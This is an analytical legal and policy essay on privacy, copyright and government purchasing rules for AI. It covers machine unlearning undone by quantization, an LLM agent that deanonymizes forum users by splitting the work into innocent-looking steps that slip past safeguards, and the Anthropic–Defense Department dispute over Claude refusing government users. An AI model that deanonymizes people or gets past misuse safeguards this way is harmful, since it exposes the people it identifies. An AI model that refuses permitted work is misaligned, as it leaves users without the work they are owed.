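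Retraining a model without a person's data is the only certain way to delete that data from it, but a frontier training run takes far too long to repeat for each request. A developer could collect deletion requests and leave all of that data out of its next model, but the old model would stay in use until then.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposed a method that takes less computation. The developer divides the data into, for example, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. Deleting one person's data then requires retraining only one model, on a twentieth of the data. This suits simple classifiers better than chatbots, because a language model trained on a twentieth of the data would be much weaker.

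Most research on language models instead adjusts the finished weights so that the model stops producing the unwanted text. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this effect survives quantization, a routine form of compression that rounds each weight to a coarser value. With unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities, the models retained on average 21% of the targeted knowledge before quantization and 83% after rounding to four bits.

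Compression can undo unlearning because these methods change each weight only slightly, to avoid damaging the rest of the model. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.48 and compression then rounds to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.5 and the change disappears. A company could pass its own deletion test on the full model and then serve customers a compressed copy that retains most of what was supposed to be deleted.

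Prevention works better but reduces performance. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a small language model trained with differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise during training to limit the influence of any single example. Google's tests detected no memorization, but the company said models trained this way performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

An output filter is the cheapest option, and the wording of AB 1008 gives a company some reason to think it is enough. But a filter doesn't help if the developer has released the weights publicly.

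### Do privacy harms grow with capability?

A critic of the separation could accept this reasoning but object that it covers only data a company holds. A capable model can also infer facts about people that it was never given, and if models get better at this with each generation, privacy begins to look like a frontier risk.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for the objection. The researchers studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities they knew from LinkedIn links in the users' profiles. A language model summarized each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent then searched the web for the person. It correctly named 226 of the 338 (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile.

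In a larger test, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to their owners' accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. One model extracted biographical details, a search tool found the 100 most similar accounts, and other models picked the most likely match and assigned it a confidence level. When the researchers let the system skip uncertain matches so that 99% of its guesses would be correct, it found 45.1% of the matches, or about 445 people. An older statistical method found 0.1%, or about one person.

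These were easy targets, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, because people who link to their LinkedIn pages are not trying to hide. On a harder task, matching users across Reddit's movie forums by their opinions of films, the system found only 2.8% at the same level of accuracy. The researchers also concluded that the models mostly used clues a skilled investigator would notice. But the agent was cheaper, since it could attempt 1,000 accounts for at most $4,000, while an investigator might spend hours on one.

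Capability clearly helped, since letting the final model reason for longer raised the share of matches found in the LinkedIn test from 36.0% to 45.1%. But that improvement came from computation at the time of use, which the frontier bills' thresholds do not count. It also disappeared when the researchers accepted 90% accuracy. At that level, the search tool alone found 26.3% of the matches, and such tools are usually much smaller than frontier models.

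Evidence on guessing personal traits supports the same conclusion. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) found that models trained on more text were generally better at inferring facts about a writer. Qwen3 models, trained on 36 trillion tokens (word fragments), did better than Llama 2 models, trained on 2 trillion. Model size alone did not reliably predict performance. By the usual rule of thumb, training an eight-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10^24 operations, roughly a sixtieth of the frontier threshold.

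Some of the alarm about inference may also be overdone. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026) tested what six automated readers, four of them language models, could infer from public traces. For almost half of the questions, none of the six ever gave the correct answer, and always guessing the most common answer would have earned most of each reader's score. A model that guesses a programmer is male will often be right without having learned anything about that programmer.

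These harms do grow with capability, as the objection says, but they appear well below the frontier, and a privacy statute can regulate them at any level of capability. California's definition of personal information already includes inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone. Quinlan reports that recent amendments in several states restrict sensitive-data inferences, among other things. With some exceptions, California also forbids any "business or other person" to re-identify patient records that a hospital has stripped of identifiers, whatever model they use.

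Simple controls on a product can help too. *Unmitigated?* (2026) cites a Microsoft test in which a model inferred sensitive traits from people's voices in 27% of prompts. Instructing the model not to do so cut the rate to 0.4%. The model was just as capable as before, and a privacy regulator could require the instruction without asking how much computation went into training the model.

The reply is weaker against a stalker. State privacy laws mostly bind businesses, and many exclude information that people have made public, which is what the agent searched. A general ban on re-identifying people would cover the stalker but would be hard to enforce against someone working alone at home. The developer is better placed to prevent the harm, by training the model to refuse or by watching for misuse. Lermen and colleagues are also pessimistic about these safeguards, because their method divides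 the work into summaries, searches and rankings that each look innocent. A legislature could still require developers to test for re-identification before release, but to reach the models that can already do it, the requirement would have to cover training runs far below 10^26 operations.

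## Why is copyright handled outside frontier-model safety law?

A federal AI bill can preserve most privacy law by leaving state statutes in place, but copyright law is already federal. The current dispute is over whether AI developers may train models on books, articles and pictures without the copyright owners' permission, and whether Congress or the courts should decide.

### Why a savings clause does little for copyright

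Section 301 of the Copyright Act displaces state-law rights that are "equivalent" to those federal copyright grants, such as the right to copy a work or sell copies of it. Another federal statute gives federal courts exclusive jurisdiction over copyright claims. A novelist who thinks a developer copied her book therefore has to sue under federal law in federal court.

If Tennessee required AI developers to pay songwriters $1 for every song used in training, a federal judge would almost certainly block the law because it would in effect give songwriters a right to charge for copying. In 2021, Maryland passed a milder law requiring publishers that sold e-books to the public to license them to libraries on reasonable terms. A federal judge blocked it the next year because it conflicted with the Copyright Act.

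States can still protect things that copyright doesn't cover. A singer's voice is not a work of authorship, so Tennessee's 2024 law against AI imitations of musicians has a much better chance of surviving a federal preemption challenge than a state copyright law would.

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would not affect federal copyright claims, so the risk to copyright owners from Congress is a new federal statute that declares training on their works lawful.

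Copyright law also has strong remedies, so an owner with a good case has little need of a safety law's penalties. An owner who registered a work in time can ask for $750 to $30,000 per infringed work without proving any loss, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. Publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft assert 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). If each work qualified for a separate award, the minimum total would be $8.1 billion. The real figure could be far lower, because the law counts all the parts of a compilation as one work.

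### The four fair-use factors

Copying a protected work without permission is lawful if it is fair use. The Copyright Act tells judges to consider four factors:

- **The purpose and character of the use.** A use is "transformative" if it has a new purpose instead of substituting for the original. Commercial use counts somewhat against the copier.
- **The nature of the work.** Novels get more protection than factual writing.
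- **The amount copied.** Developers usually copy whole works, but judges ask whether the purpose required that much.
- **The effect on the market for the work.** This includes markets the owner might reasonably enter later, such as translations.

Judges weigh the factors together, so a side can lose on one factor and still win the case. The table shows which side each factor favored in the three main decisions on AI training.

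| Factor | *Bartz v. Anthropic* (training only) | *Kadrey v. Meta* | *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (appeal) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose and character | Anthropic | Meta | Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | Authors | Authors | Ross, slightly |
| Amount copied | Anthropic | Meta | Thomson Reuters |
| Market effect | Anthropic | Meta | Thomson Reuters |

The side that won each case lost the second factor, which suggests how little weight it carries.

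### *Bartz* and *Kadrey*

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes that in June 2025 Judge William Alsup considered the training separately from the library of pirated books. He held that the training was fair use, and so was scanning the books the company had bought. Keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not, even though Anthropic trained on some of them. The writers who sued Anthropic had not alleged that Claude gave its users copies of their books, and a case with such evidence might have gone differently.

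Anthropic then settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the court approved the settlement in July 2026. The settlement covers about 480,000 books, or a little over $3,100 per book before legal fees. Buying a $20 copy of each would have cost less than $10 million. Anthropic had won on training, so it was paying for how it got the books, although the payment is sometimes described as the price of training without a license.

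Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a lawsuit by 13 authors. Meta had trained its Llama models on books from pirate libraries. Chhabria agreed that training was highly transformative, but he considered market harm the most important factor and found that the authors had presented almost no useful evidence of it. In tests, Llama produced no more than 50 words from any of their books.

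Chhabria also described an argument, called market dilution, that he thought could win in a later case. A model trained on romance novels might help people produce thousands of new ones, and readers might buy those instead, even if none of the new novels copied a sentence. The law professor Matthew Sag notes in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* that this discussion was dicta, meaning remarks that were unnecessary to the result and don't bind other judges.

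The two judges also disagreed about piracy. Alsup treated the pirated library as a separate use, whereas Chhabria thought the downloading had to be judged in light of the training it was for. A developer's liability for pirated books may therefore depend on which approach its judge takes.

### *Ross*, the first appeals court ruling

The third case, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, concerned a much simpler system. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions and wrote no text of its own. Contractors prepared about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages graded by how well they answered it (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). They based many of the questions on headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. A headnote is an editor's short summary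 of a point of law in an opinion.

The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, left most of the dispute for a jury in 2023. He changed his mind in *Memorandum Opinion* (Bibas, 2025) and ruled that Ross's copying was not fair use. The Third Circuit affirmed that ruling on September 29, 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls the Third Circuit's decision the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

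Ross argued that its customers never saw the headnotes because it used them only in training. The court accepted that this was arguably a slight difference. But Westlaw used headnotes to help people find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a competing product that did the same thing. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* quotes the court's conclusion that the use was therefore "minimally transformative at best."

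*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) discusses the remaining factors. Ross said it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, or about 22,000. The ruling covers 2,243 that Ross had plainly copied. The court replied that Ross had needed none of the headnotes, because it could have written its own questions from about ten million free court opinions. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote. Thomson Reuters won on market harm because Ross meant to replace Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

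Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling extends. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) presents the rights holders' view. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (Authors Alliance, 2026) argues that the headnotes should never have been protected, because of the merger doctrine. Under that doctrine, if an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, copyright protects none of them, because otherwise the first person to write the idea down would own it. On this argument, the doctrine covers headnotes because there are a limited number of ways to summarize a court's holding in a sentence or two.

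Mills reads the decision as a rule that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. That reading is broader than the court's summary of its holding, which relies on direct competition and a "highly similar purpose" and does not mention licensing. The court also emphasized that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. A chatbot's developer can argue that people use its product for many things besides reading the news. That argument would be weaker for a developer that trained a model on one newspaper's archive to sell news summaries to that newspaper's readers.

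None of the three decisions depended on how powerful the model was. Ross, the only developer that lost, had by far the weakest system. A compute threshold would have exempted Ross despite its unlawful copying, and could have covered much larger models whose training was fair use.

### Which market losses count

The most important disagreement is about the fourth factor. Rights holders say that developers who train without permission deprive them of license fees. Alsup and Chhabria rejected this argument as circular, because an owner loses a fee only if the developer owed one, and the developer owed nothing if the training was fair use. But Bibas counted harm to a potential market for training data.

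The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues in a brief in the OpenAI litigation that "robust licensing markets" for training already exist. This eases the circularity problem, because judges can point to real deals rather than hypothetical ones. Still, a signed contract doesn't prove that the law required one, since a developer may pay for faster access or to avoid a lawsuit. Sag adds that deals so far cover a tiny fraction of the data frontier models need, and doubts that a market could ever cover trillions of words.

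Market dilution is the one argument in which a model's capability might matter, because a model would have to write fiction reasonably well before it could threaten novelists. But the relevant ability is narrow, so training computation would still be a poor guide to the harm. A fairly small model that generated convincing background music could harm composers more than a frontier model that excelled at chemistry.

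The Copyright Office supported the dilution theory in a May 2025 report on AI training. It concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not. Noncommercial research was at the safer end, and commercial use of huge collections of protected works to produce competing material was at the riskier end, especially if the developer had obtained the works illegally. President Trump fired the office's director, Shira Perlmutter, the day after the report came out. Fischer and Flynn (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that Perlmutter's lawsuit over the firing was still going on.

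### The case against OpenAI and Microsoft

The next major ruling will probably come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, who is handling lawsuits by the *New York Times*, the Authors Guild and others. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide fair use without a trial. OpenAI and Microsoft say their models learn from the works and don't reproduce them (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The publishers say the companies made unlicensed copies to build products that compete with journalism. Stein approved 56 briefs from outsiders on November 6.

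The Justice Department had already filed its own statement, on September 1, in support of the AI companies. ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld (2026), in *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*, summarizes its main arguments:

- Training is "exceedingly transformative," because the developer copies text to learn statistical patterns in language.
- Judges should consider training separately from whatever the model later produces. An output that copies an article may infringe even if the training did not.
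- Market dilution is a "deeply flawed" theory, because copyright does not protect a writer from new works in the same genre.
- A duty to buy licenses would leave the field to the few companies that could afford them.

The Justice Department also argued that paid licensing would put American AI companies at a competitive disadvantage (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*).

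Both sides cite the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, which requires judges to examine the specific use in dispute. The Justice Department takes this as a reason to separate training from outputs. The Copyright Alliance uses it to argue that a new technology alone doesn't justify copying, particularly if the developer's product competes with the originals. *Ross* fits the Alliance's reading somewhat better, since the Third Circuit considered the product Ross was building as well as the training step. But Stein's court is in the Second Circuit and doesn't have to follow the Third.

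Stein can also ignore the Justice Department, which is not a party. Publishers have attacked the department's argument about licensing, and Fischer and Flynn report that its filing surprised both the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office. The filing is hard to treat as the settled view of the government's copyright experts, since the Copyright Office had endorsed the theory that the department called deeply flawed.

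Whatever Stein decides, an appeal is likely, and other courts will keep hearing similar cases. Plaintiffs filed eight new AI copyright lawsuits in November 2026 alone, according to *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026).

### Should Congress decide instead?

Congress could end the uncertainty by amending the Copyright Act. It could declare training lawful, require permission, or allow training in return for a fee set by law. Copyright law has used the last option for music since 1909, letting musicians record their own version of a published song if they pay a statutory royalty.

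In its March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress to do none of these things and to leave the question to the courts, but it also stated the administration's view that training does not violate copyright law. The administration did not stay neutral in court, as the Justice Department's filing six months later shows.

The White House framework did suggest that Congress let copyright owners negotiate as a group without antitrust liability, as long as the law did not address whether developers need a license. Without that protection, if 10,000 novelists agreed on a price for training data, a developer might accuse them of illegal price fixing. Even with it, the novelists would have a weak bargaining position until they won in court, because a developer that expects to win on fair use has little reason to pay much.

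The Copyright Office disagreed with the White House about the merits but also advised against government intervention in the licensing market for now. Developers have won two of the three main rulings and have the Justice Department's support, so a new statute is a risk for them. Rights holders have a $1.5 billion settlement and a win on appeal, and many of them fear that Congress would replace their right to refuse with a compulsory fee. Neither side has much reason to want the copyright question in a frontier-safety bill, where a late compromise could decide it.

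Senator Blackburn's March draft combined AI safety with protections for creators. Its copyright portions come from the NO FAKES Act, according to Duball's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*. That bill would give people control over digital replicas of their voice and likeness, and the White House has also recommended federal legislation on this subject. Blackburn's draft would also set federal guidelines for marking and detecting AI-generated content. These provisions would not help a novelist whose books a developer had used for training.

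### California's disclosure law

Before an author can sue over training, she has to find out whether a developer used her work. California's AB 2013 is meant to make that easier. Since January 2026 it has required developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to post a summary of their training data. The summary must cover, among other things:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
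- whether they contain material protected by copyright, trademark or patent
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- whether they contain personal information
- when the developer collected the data

The duty applies to the company that builds or substantially modifies the system, even a three-person firm that trained an image generator on scraped illustrations.

Section 301 probably does not displace AB 2013, because AB 2013 gives authors no right to prevent copying or charge for it. A federal AI law could still displace AB 2013, which was much more likely to survive under the July bill than under the June draft.

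Authors may not learn much from the law. It requires a "high-level summary," so a developer might comply by stating that it used licensed books and public web pages, some of them under copyright. A novelist would learn that books were used but not whether hers was one of them. Developers, however, worry about revealing too much. Elon Musk's company xAI sued California at the end of 2025, arguing that the law forced it to disclose trade secrets and violated its freedom of speech.

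The TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch of Vermont reintroduced in July 2025, would give copyright owners a more direct way to find out whether a developer had trained on their work, by letting them use a subpoena to ask. The bill would work through copyright law and would not need a frontier-safety statute.

### The EU put copyright in its AI law

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a summary of the content they trained on. EU law generally allows companies to copy lawfully accessible works for data analysis unless the owners reserve their rights, for example through a machine-readable notice on a website. The copyright policy has to respect these opt-outs.

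The EU's AI Act includes copyright duties, and the US Congress could also put them in a federal AI law, so leaving them out is a choice. But the EU's copyright duties apply to general-purpose models, not just the most powerful ones. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model can count as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations, one thousandth of the American threshold for frontier models. The act's extra safety duties are in a separate article and start at a higher threshold, so a developer can owe the copyright duties without owing the safety ones.

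The act also aims to affect training outside Europe. *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts the department's position with the act's Recital 106, an explanatory passage under which companies offering models in the EU should respect its copyright opt-outs wherever they train. Suppose a developer in Texas trains on French news sites that have opted out, and an American judge rules that this is fair use. The developer might still breach the AI Act by selling the model in France. How far the EU can insist on this is disputed, because recitals are not binding on their own and a country's copyright law normally applies only within its borders.

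The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, though models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to impose fines only since August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

During that first year, compliance depended heavily on a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise not to crawl known piracy sites, to obey opt-out notices, to take steps against infringing outputs, and to give copyright owners a way to complain. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still obey Article 53 and show in some other way that they comply.

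The public summaries give more detail than AB 2013 requires, but still too little for many authors. Under the Commission's template, a developer lists the top 10% of the web domains it scraped, measured by the amount of content taken. A large newspaper would probably appear on that list, but a poet's small personal website probably would not. In March 2026 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for fuller disclosure of the protected works used in training.

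Only the Commission can enforce Article 53, and a breach of it does not prove infringement. Copyright owners who want compensation still have to sue under national copyright law. GEMA, a German music-rights society, sued OpenAI over nine songs whose lyrics the company's models had memorized, and won under German copyright law in a Munich court in November 2025. GEMA had sued before the AI Act's copyright duties began to apply.

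## Why are government purchasing rules exempt, and how much can they do?

A purchasing rule binds only companies that choose to sell to the government, whereas privacy and copyright laws bind companies whether or not they agree. Both the White House and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would have let states keep setting terms for the AI they buy. The legal reason long predates AI. Courts treat a government buying things for itself as a customer rather than a regulator, provided it acts like a customer.

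### When a government counts as a customer

Lawyers call this the market-participant doctrine. Its leading case is *Building and Construction Trades Council v. Associated Builders* (1993), usually known as *Boston Harbor*. A federal court had ordered a Massachusetts water authority to clean up the harbor, a ten-year project expected to cost $6.1 billion. To avoid strikes, the authority's project manager negotiated an agreement with the construction unions, and the authority required every contractor on the job to accept it. Nonunion contractors sued, arguing that federal labor law preempted the requirement.

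The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the authority. A private developer could have insisted on the same terms to get an expensive project finished on time, and federal labor law did not stop a public owner from doing the same. Massachusetts would have lost if it had imposed those terms on every construction site in the state, because it would then have been regulating.

*Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986) shows the limit. If a company broke federal labor law three times in five years, Wisconsin refused to buy from it for three years. The state banned Gould, a manufacturer, because of violations by divisions outside Wisconsin. The violations had no bearing on whether its products worked or arrived on time. The Court held, again unanimously, that the state was using its purchases to punish companies for breaking labor law, a job Congress had given to a federal agency.

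Two later cases are relevant to AI purchasing rules. In 2007 a federal appeals court let California require public agencies to buy cleaner vehicles for their own fleets, although federal law generally stops states and cities from setting emission standards for new vehicles. A government can therefore set a standard for its own purchases that it could not impose on everyone. But in *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law restricting state purchases from companies doing business in Burma because it conflicted with federal sanctions. The state could not avoid that conflict by limiting the law to its own purchases.

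### A state that buys only audited models

Suppose Ohio buys AI only from developers that have passed an outside safety audit. Ohio would need the market-participant doctrine to defend this rule only if Congress passed a preemptive law like the July bill.

Ohio has a strong case if the audit covers the model it is buying. A state that wants a chatbot to help process benefit claims has the same reasons as a bank does to ask whether the model leaks data or takes actions nobody requested. The case is weaker if the audit is about biological weapons, since a benefits office has little use for the results. Ohio could reply that a developer with poor control over its models is a risky supplier, especially if the state plans to run an AI agent inside its own network.

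The rule looks much more like *Gould* if it covers models that Ohio isn't buying. If a developer offered Ohio an audited chatbot and the state refused it because the company sold an unaudited video generator to others, Ohio would be trying to change how the developer runs its whole business. A blacklist of companies that had once violated California's SB 53 would have the same problem.

The July bill's exemption for state procurement might protect even those versions. The labor statute in *Gould* had no such exemption, and Congress can permit state rules that its laws would otherwise preempt. A developer would argue that a rule about products the state never buys is not a procurement rule. The exemption doesn't clearly mention cities, but they could fall back on *Boston Harbor*, whose doctrine also protects local buyers.

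### What a vendor must supply to a federal agency

Procurement statutes and the Constitution set most of the limits on federal buyers, but *Gould* can also matter. In 1996 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, relied on the reasoning in *Gould* to strike down President Clinton's order barring federal contracts with companies that permanently replaced striking workers.

Within those limits, a president can change purchasing rules quickly. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency spending and management for the White House, issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. The memorandum on use, M-25-21, applies its strictest rules to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. Afterwards, the agency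 must monitor the system, train the staff who oversee it and give people a way to appeal. Because the category depends on how a system is used, a small program that flags disability claims for denial can qualify even though a frontier model that drafts press releases probably doesn't.

The memorandum on acquisition, M-25-22, covers contracts that agencies have put out for bids since autumn 2025, but not national security systems. A vendor may not train commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's explicit consent. Contracts must also make it practical for the agency to leave the vendor, for example by letting it take its data to a competitor.

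The third rule concerns what models say. In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. OMB's guidance, M-26-04, followed in December. An agency buying a language model must get at least the following from the vendor:

- an acceptable use policy, which lists what customers may and may not do with the model
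- a model card, system card or data card, meaning a summary of how the developer built and tested the product
- training materials or other help for the people who will use it
- a way for users to report outputs that break the two principles

An agency can ask for more, including information about training, bias tests and the vendor's hidden instructions to the model. The order advises agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. Contracts must require the vendor to pay for removing its model if the agency cancels because the vendor broke the principles and failed to fix the problem.

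A large developer already has most of these documents, so it has little new paperwork to do. Neutrality is harder to define because contracting officers have no agreed numerical test for it, and two of them could reasonably disagree about whether the same answer on immigration or gender is neutral. A vendor could also comply by adjusting the instructions in its government product without changing its consumer product.

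In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts that many agencies buy through, published a draft clause that went further. It would give the government a license to use a vendor's AI for any lawful government purpose, require American AI systems, and restrict the vendor's use of government data. The Defense Department had adopted a similar policy in January, when Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. OMB asks vendors for their acceptable use policies, while the Defense Department wants contracts that prevent those policies from ruling out any lawful use.

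### State purchasing rules

California's rules resemble OMB's but focus on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. They stem from an executive order Governor Newsom signed in September 2023. A company bidding for a state contract must disclose whether its product includes generative AI. If it does, the company fills in a factsheet on matters such as the model's purpose, training data, performance and bias. The agency's chief information officer then assesses the risk and, if the risk is more than low, consults the state's technology department. The state may add special contract terms or reject a bid it considers too risky. These duties apply both to frontier developers and to companies reselling somebody else's small model.

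Newsom signed another order in March 2026, a month after the Anthropic dispute became public. It gave state agencies 120 days to recommend certifications in which vendors would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. It also directed the state's information security chief to review federal decisions to label companies supply-chain risks, so that California could keep buying from those it considered improperly labeled.

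A 2023 Connecticut statute requires an inventory of the AI systems that state agencies use that lists each system's name, vendor and function, and whether it makes or supports decisions on its own. Since February 2024, agencies have also had to assess whether an AI system would cause unlawful discrimination before they start using it. The duty falls on the agency, but a vendor that can't answer the agency's questions is likely to lose the sale.

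### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, is the best test so far of what a very large customer can make a developer do. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how the dispute began.

Defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. From March 2025 they also had Claude Gov, a version for national security work. That July, the Defense Department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial terms and allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but they still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

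In fall 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose targets without human control, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. Anthropic also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

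On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The threats were inconsistent, since they implied that Claude was both essential and a danger to national security. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that defense contractors could not do business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military.

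Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the department had relied on two different supply-chain statutes. In late March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked much of the government's action. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit declined to pause the exclusion it was reviewing. MeriTalk reported that the decisions left Anthropic excluded from Defense Department contracts but free to work with other agencies.

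### Two courts disagree

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim, finding that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had not given it a fair chance to respond first. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum. By then its lawyers had backed away from the claim that Anthropic could access Claude after the military had installed it, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models of its kind. Lin accepted that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice," but held that it could not ban its contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work.

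The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the other statute on September 25, voting two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). That statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets an agency exclude a technology supplier to reduce the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas held that the department had good reason to see such a risk. Anthropic trains Claude to decline some tasks, Claude had refused government users more than once, and the two sides had recently disagreed about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation overseas.

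The courts read some of the same facts very differently. Lin examined one set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had promptly helped fix the problem. Lin also found that Anthropic's two remaining restrictions were only written terms, since the company could neither see how the military used Claude nor block a use it disliked. These findings weaken the fear of a sudden refusal in wartime but do not eliminate it, because Anthropic could still train a future version of Claude to behave differently.

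On free speech, the majority's timeline, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), shows that Anthropic had advocated limits on the use of AI since its founding, yet the department awarded it a contract in July 2025 and then tried to expand the relationship. The department acted only after Amodei rejected the "all lawful uses" term, so the majority concluded that it acted because of Anthropic's refusal, not its advocacy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute did not authorize the exclusion.

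The words "otherwise manipulate" are the hardest to interpret. In ordinary English, a company that trains its model to refuse certain orders may be manipulating the model's design. But the other verbs in the list describe what a spy or saboteur would do, and Anthropic had told its customer exactly what it would not permit. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements about the law point to different threats.

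The Pentagon's supporters think the practical problem matters more, because a commander who plans an operation around an AI system needs to know that the supplier won't object halfway through. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the department, complains in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business.

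That argument justifies choosing another supplier, but it is a weaker justification for labeling the company a security risk. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* observed that the department had used a rarely invoked exclusion law instead of ending the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. The label also did more damage than a canceled contract would have. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes that Anthropic presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, compared with $200 million for the agreement itself.

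*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in Defense Department work. The ruling did not revive the wider ban that Judge Lin had struck down. An aircraft maker could not use Claude to design a fighter jet for the Air Force, but under Lin's ruling it could still use it to design an airliner.

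On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

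The department's purchasing power only partly changed Anthropic's policy. Anthropic built a special version of its model and gave up most of its restrictions during negotiations. It kept the last two, even when the threat grew from losing a contract to losing much of its other business.

### Can purchasing replace regulation?

Purchasing rules are attractive mainly because they can take effect quickly. Hegseth ordered the new contract language on January 9 and formally excluded Anthropic on March 3, less than eight weeks later. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have given large developers at least a year to publish a safety framework. Agencies can also ask for things that a legislature would struggle to define, such as a demonstration that a product works on their own files.

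Purchasing rules can be withdrawn as quickly as they are issued. The Biden administration issued its memorandum on buying AI in the fall of 2024, and the Trump administration replaced it about six months later. A developer might reasonably hesitate to redesign a model around terms that may not last past the next election.

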